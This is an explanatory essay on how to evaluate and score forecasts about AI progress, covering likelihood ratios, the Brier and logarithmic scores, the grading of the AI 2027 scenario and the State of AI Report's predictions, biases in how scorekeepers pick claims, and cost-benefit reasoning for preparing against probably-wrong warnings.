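In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict when models would gain an ability, without examining the models' internals. They finetuned models too small to do a task, which means giving them extra training on examples of it. Finetuned models began to succeed at a smaller size than ordinary ones, and more examples lowered that size further. The team fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to few or no examples to estimate when ordinary models would start to succeed. In the best cases, they predicted this for models trained with up to four times as much computing as the largest one they had used.

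Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount of computation used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, the method would give at most about a year's notice. That would be extremely useful, but only for abilities that someone has thought to test and can collect enough examples of. Thousands of examples would be hard to collect for an ability such as inventing a new branch of science.

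The public may also learn of a warning later than the companies do, because companies can withhold the evidence, as Anthropic did with most of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine them. So even people with nearly full access to a leading company could not say clearly whether they were seeing early signs of a leap.

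### How strong the evidence is

Progress is strong evidence that a leap is near only if we would have been unlikely to see that progress with the leap far off. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds that it is near = old odds × (chance of the observation if near / chance of the observation if far)

Suppose "near" means transformative AI within two years, and we start with a 10 percent chance of it, or odds of 1 to 9. If transformative AI is near, test scores should very probably have kept rising at their usual rate over the past year, so we might put the chance of that rise at 90 percent. But scores could easily have risen at the same rate with transformative AI ten years away, and we might put the chance of the rise in that case at 60 percent. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds by 1.5 raises the probability from 10 percent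 to only about 14 percent.

The history of the time horizon suggests that 60 percent is not too high. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Anyone who took this growth as a sign of transformation within two years would have been wrong every year from 2019 through 2024. Because the growth has been visible every year, it isn't enough by itself to identify the year before the leap.

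Other observations distinguish the two cases better. The percentages below are invented, and each row starts again from 10 percent:

| Observation | Chance if near | Chance if far | Likelihood ratio | 10 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores rise at the usual rate | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Test scores stop rising | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Agents finish week-long checkable tasks half the time | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
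| Agents design no useful tests of AI | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Agents choose and complete good months-long research projects unaided | 60% | 3% | 20 | 69% |

A stall in progress would lower the probability by more than another ordinary year raises it, so a person can consistently say that the trend matters a great deal and that its continuation is not very informative. The level AI has reached is stronger evidence than the steadiness of its progress, because a 40-hour horizon is less likely than a four-minute one if transformation is far off. The rows can't simply be multiplied together, because the observations depend on one another.

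Most of the disagreement about the argument concerns the third column. Christiano and Cotra think that AI good enough to do week-long research tasks will soon speed up research enormously, so they consider such AI unlikely if superintelligence is still ten years off. Marcus thinks language models could get that far and still lack something essential, so he considers the same results almost as likely if superintelligence is ten years off as if it is near. Both sides expect scores on checkable tasks to rise for another year, so that would not settle the disagreement. They make different predictions about judgment tasks and about agents' success on real work inside AI companies. Marcus would find a doubling every four months in that work much harder to explain than one more saturated benchmark.

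## Scoring near-term claims over several years

Christiano and Marcus could each write down how often they expect agents to succeed at real research work in two years' time, and someone else could check. Most public claims about AI need some repair before anyone can do that. A reader with a spreadsheet can make the repairs:

1. Copy the exact words and the date.
2. Name the event and the population it covers, such as one company's code or everyone's.
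3. Name the person or group that will decide whether the event has happened.
4. Turn hedges such as "may" and "probably" into a probability.
5. Settle all of this before the deadline, including what to do if the evidence disappears.
6. Enter each later version of the claim as a new row and keep the old ones, since the slip rate comes from comparing them.
7. Score the whole series, not its best or worst member.

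It is easy to make mistakes even in the first step, recording what was predicted. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, listed the research group Forethought as predicting a century's worth of progress by 2035. A reader pointed out that Forethought meant the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is, and she replaced the entry. Another forecaster reminded her that her list left out the probability, about 75 percent, attached to the forecast she had quoted.

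The fifth step matters because companies can change the thing a forecast depends on. In the survey of 421 volunteers that Epoch AI analyzed, one question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework that April, so nobody could settle the question. One good safeguard is to write down in advance what would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, does this for every verdict.

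### "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report (2026), which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, ends with predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Eight of the nine forecasts in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) describe an event, such as a US state passing a law that makes businesses accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents, while the full text of the ninth is "AGI 2027."

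Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, sorted the nine claims by how easily an outsider could grade them from public information. He rated four as easy, two as moderately hard and two as hard, and judged the ninth impossible to grade because AGI has no definition. At the end of 2027, one person could say AGI had arrived and another that it was far off, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Lee also defends leaving out a definition, since the line may be more of a slogan for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and omitting the definition could be more honest when the choice largely decides the answer. But a forecaster who can't choose between two definitions can give a probability for each.

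One definition that would work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. By Lee's account, it requires AI to outdo the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. With that as a basis, "AGI next year" could become:

> There is a 70 percent chance that by 31 December 2027 a single AI system will do at least 180 of 200 non-physical work tasks better than nine in ten professionals in the relevant field, for no more than five times their usual fee. Three judges with no stake in an AI company will choose the tasks before 1 January 2027 and mark the work without knowing who or what produced it. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the forecast counts as wrong.

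The 70 percent and the 200 tasks are invented, since the report gives no probability or test. This version would fail if, for example, the system managed only 170 tasks, cost eight times as much as a person, or arrived in February 2028. Its last sentence gives the forecaster a reason to make sure somebody runs the test.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly restated Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 so that it could prove false, then put the chance of it coming true at around 6 percent. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but also wanted intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner.

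A more precise forecast is more useful but less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that a vague scenario has a better chance of being right, but that he thought it worth working through a specific one even if that particular course of events was unlikely. A grader who counts only correct forecasts will therefore favor the vaguest forecasters.

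### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no forecast, the Brier score is a single squared error:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and someone who always says 50 percent averages 0.25.

The logarithmic score depends on the probability q that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−log₂ q

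The logarithmic score is measured in bits, and lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent scores one bit whether or not the event happens. Someone who is certain of a wrong answer gets an infinite score for that forecast, and their average stays infinite however accurate their later forecasts are.

Under both rules, forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so. Exaggerating to 90 percent worsens the expected score to 0.25.

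Suppose two sources forecast every six months whether a breakthrough will come in the next six months, and it comes in the sixth period. The source that always gives an 80 percent chance scores 0.64 in each of the first five periods and 0.04 in the last, an average of 0.54. The source that always gives a 15 percent chance scores 0.02 in each of the first five and 0.72 in the last, an average of 0.14.

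| Chance stated each half-year | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 | 1.99 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 bit |
| 15% | 0.14 | 0.65 bits |
| 0% | 0.17 | Infinite |
| 5% four times, then 20%, then 60% | 0.04 | 0.23 bits |

The event happened in one period out of six, so 15 percent is close to the best forecast for a source that always gives the same number. But this source gave no more warning in the sixth half-year than in the first. Only the last source gave more warning in the sixth, and its score is by far the best.

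The source that always predicts "no", like Alexander's painted rock, gets nearly as good a Brier score as the 15 percent source. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct. In several of those he recalls, he predicted that something would not happen or would not work. A person who knew little about AI could have got many of those right by expecting no big change.

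In Epoch AI's survey, the median volunteer gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI's own staff decided the ratings.

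Redwood Research used the logarithmic score to grade Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code in three to six months. It took the middle of that range as his median and inferred that he thought the event about 65 percent likely within six months. Redwood judged that the event didn't happen in time, so Amodei had given 35 percent to the true outcome, for a penalty of 1.5 bits. Redwood guessed that its own forecast would have beaten his by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit lead means having given twice as much probability to what happened, so Redwood would have put the chance of a miss at just over 70 percent.

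A listener who had trusted the two equally should now favor Redwood by a little over two to one, which is a small change given how well known the miss is. Redwood also didn't write down a probability beforehand, so the one used for it here is a guess made in hindsight.

Amodei's score depends on what probability we assign to his hedge. If "I think we'll be there" meant 50 percent, his Brier score is 0.25. At 65 percent it is 0.42, and at 80 percent it is 0.64. When a speaker won't give a number, it is fairest to write down a low and a high probability before the deadline and score both.

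### Repeated forecasts of one event

The five forecasts in the table that the 80 percent source got wrong were all about the same breakthrough, so a single false belief, such as that only one more idea was needed, could have caused every miss. Five misses on unrelated events would be much stronger evidence against the source, because a forecaster who is right on 80 percent of such forecasts would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries.

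The ranking of the sources also depends on the date of the breakthrough. If it had come in the first half-year, the 80 percent source would have scored 0.04 and the 15 percent source 0.72. If it had come in the second, the 80 percent source would still have been slightly ahead, with 0.34 against 0.37. The 80 percent source's score of 0.54 fairly summarizes how misleading it was about this event, but is a much weaker guide to how it will do on the next one.

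It is therefore better to average the scores for each event first and then average across events. Suppose the 80 percent source also made one forecast about each of four other events and scored 0.10 on all four. Averaging all ten rows gives 0.36, while averaging the five events gives 0.19. The first figure is higher because six of the ten rows are repeated forecasts about the same event.

When someone revises a forecast before its deadline, their score should be the average of the daily scores, each based on the forecast that stood that day. If the forecasts were weighted equally instead, someone who said in January that AGI would probably arrive this year, and lowered the chance to 1 percent on 30 December, would have the second forecast count for half of their score.

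### Late forecasts and wrong ones

Neither score distinguishes a forecast that comes true a month late from one whose opposite happens, although the difference is large for planning. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. In 2024 it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. A reader who allowed both forecasts more time would have learned something from the one about chips but would still have been misled about robots.

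We can measure lateness as the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months, a ratio between one and three, would have done pretty well. He also found that superforecasters and the general public had expected too little progress.

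Todd's correction works for claims that have come true. For a claim that hasn't yet, we know only the minimum factor, which grows as the wait continues. In April 2024, Musk's earlier date for AI smarter than people was about 20 months away. By December 2026 listeners had waited 32 months, so his factor is at least 1.5. Leaving such claims out makes forecasters look more punctual than they are. Forecasters can also keep calling a claim late instead of wrong, so it helps to set a limit in advance. If the limit is three times the predicted wait, a one-year forecast counts as wrong after three years.

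*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) measures how fast reality moved compared with the *AI 2027* scenario, using each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. A score of 100 percent means on schedule, and 50 percent means half as fast. The combined score was about 65 percent, which the project raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. At 65 percent, the rapid rise to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

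The predictions behind the single figure varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading company.

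Several choices affect the total:

- Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power. The project averaged within each category first, to stop computing from dominating. Counting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84.
- The growth of the 80 percent time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's model that matched the scenario's dates. Compared with the curve the project had actually published, which contained an error, it was only 0.66 times as fast.
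- The project had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was about what it had originally assumed for the start, so AI Futures Project counted as slow progress what was partly a bad starting figure.

The project had sensible reasons for its weights, but weights should be set before the results come in. The choice of measure matters even more. A grade based on the figures Naam calculated for real research tasks inside OpenAI would be much lower.

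Many of the scenario's qualitative descriptions also held up, but they are harder to grade. The project wrote that companies would update their models "frequently", which one reader took to mean daily or weekly. The project also admitted that a passage on how companies train their models was already true when the scenario came out.

### How scorekeepers choose their claims

Two sets of forecasts about 2025 can leave opposite impressions. jessicata graded eleven forecasts and judged one correct, one partly correct and nine false, though some of the nine only narrowly. A group of 421 volunteers came close on several difficult benchmarks and underestimated revenue. The volunteers all answered questions that someone else had set, while jessicata took what she calls a "convenience sample", favoring specific claims that she could soon check. As she points out, people who make notable short-term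 predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI, so her list will contain too many optimists. It does include one error in the other direction, her own prediction that models would keep failing at some word puzzles that people find easy.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) strengthens the bias by logging "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be bold. By August 2026 it had settled five of the twelve and found one correct, the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Claims with the earliest deadlines are also the first that a ledger can mark as missed, so an early hit rate may be lower than the final one.

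The State of AI Report grades all of its own forecasts, which avoids the bias of picking out other people's worst ones. Since 2018 it has graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial successes. Nobody can tell whether this is good, because the forecasts have no probabilities. Getting half right would be excellent if each event had a one in ten chance and poor if each was nearly certain. The report says most of its forecasts are of unlikely events, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but tell readers little.

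Outsiders have mostly found the self-grading strict. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called that year's five out of ten "tough but fair" and quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who would have accepted seven or eight. But some older verdicts are generous. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that smaller image models would match a record of 90.88 percent with a tenth of the parameters. It awarded a hit for a model that scored 89.53 percent with about a fifth of them. Its stated policy is never to edit a forecast's wording, yet according to its own scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened one forecast about AI chips to read "acquires or builds", then graded it a hit. In October 2026 it gave partial credit to a forecast about the American midterm elections, which were still a month away.

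When Benaich (2026) introduced *The State of AI Report 2026*, he mentioned three past forecasts, all of them correct. A reader who saw only those would think his record was perfect. Benaich also invests in AI companies, which is worth recording beside his forecasts, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can't choose its own questions, but the institute's definition of AGI affects the answer. The definition is so demanding that a late date is to be expected. The median expert's date is 2050, so nobody will be able to score the forecast for decades. That date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, an outcome the experts gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, so the date with even odds is later.

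A list of forecasts can be unrepresentative even when the forecaster sets clear criteria and probabilities in advance. In January 2026 Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing that year, and five harder ones with a 20 percent chance. If her probabilities were accurate, AI should manage about four of the first group and one of the second. She reviewed the forecasts in August, with help from two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, one of the 80 percent tasks, but was far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, one of the 20 percent tasks.

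Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. But she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Requiring clear criteria therefore favors events that come early. Scoring in August adds to this bias, because a success can count at once while a failure isn't final until the end of the year.

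One of Cotra's criteria also turned out to combine two events, doing the mathematics and writing it up. She had given a 20 percent chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but other people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough for a journal. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, so she judged the forecast "beaten in spirit".

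Scorekeepers can influence which forecasts people make. Redwood Research worried that its criticism of Amodei might encourage executives to say nothing specific, and it promised to praise those who made clear predictions for the next three to twelve months. If graders embarrass only people whose forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong, others will learn to make vague ones such as "AGI 2027".

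### Acting on a claim that is probably wrong

A forecast can be unlikely to come true and still justify preparing for it. Preparation is worthwhile when

probability × avoidable loss > cost

Suppose a small company reads that within a year AI agents will routinely break into businesses like its own. The source has been wrong before, so the company puts the chance at 10 percent. A break-in would cost it $1 million. Better backups and staff training would cost $30,000 and prevent $600,000 of that loss. The expected saving is 0.10 × $600,000, or $60,000, so the company should prepare even though it thinks the forecast is 90 percent likely to be wrong. It would break even if the chance were 5 percent.

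The loss has to be avoidable. If the same measures would prevent only $200,000 of damage, the expected saving is $20,000 and the company should not pay for them. The rule also fails when people invent the numbers, because a large enough imaginary loss will justify any expense. A reader who can't defend the probability within a factor of two or three should check whether the decision changes across that range.

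Whether the source is usually late or simply wrong affects which preparations are worth buying. Backups bought this year will still work if the attacks come in three years, while a monitoring service that costs $30,000 a year would have cost $90,000 by then. For claims that tend to be late, preparations that last are better value than ones that need renewing with every new deadline. Zvi makes a similar point about superintelligence in 2027 in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

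Repeated warnings may also do harm if people stop listening. The best-known evidence comes from storms, and it is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in one summer, and found that a false alarm over the first had little effect on whether they evacuated for the second. Neither study covered forecasts about technology, so any estimate of the effect for AI forecasts is a guess.

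The company can still work out how large the effect would have to be to cancel its expected gain. Suppose its measures depend on staff taking the warning seriously, and if the attacks don't come this year, there is a 50 percent chance they come in a later one. If a false alarm now makes staff 5 percentage points less likely to respond when the attacks do come, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $600,000, or $13,500. That is almost half of the $30,000 the company expected to gain. A drop of about 11 points would cancel the whole gain.

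The company can reduce this problem by telling staff the probability along with the warning. A manager who says "there is a one in ten chance of this within a year" hasn't raised a false alarm if it doesn't happen, and after several such warnings the staff can score the manager's forecasts too.
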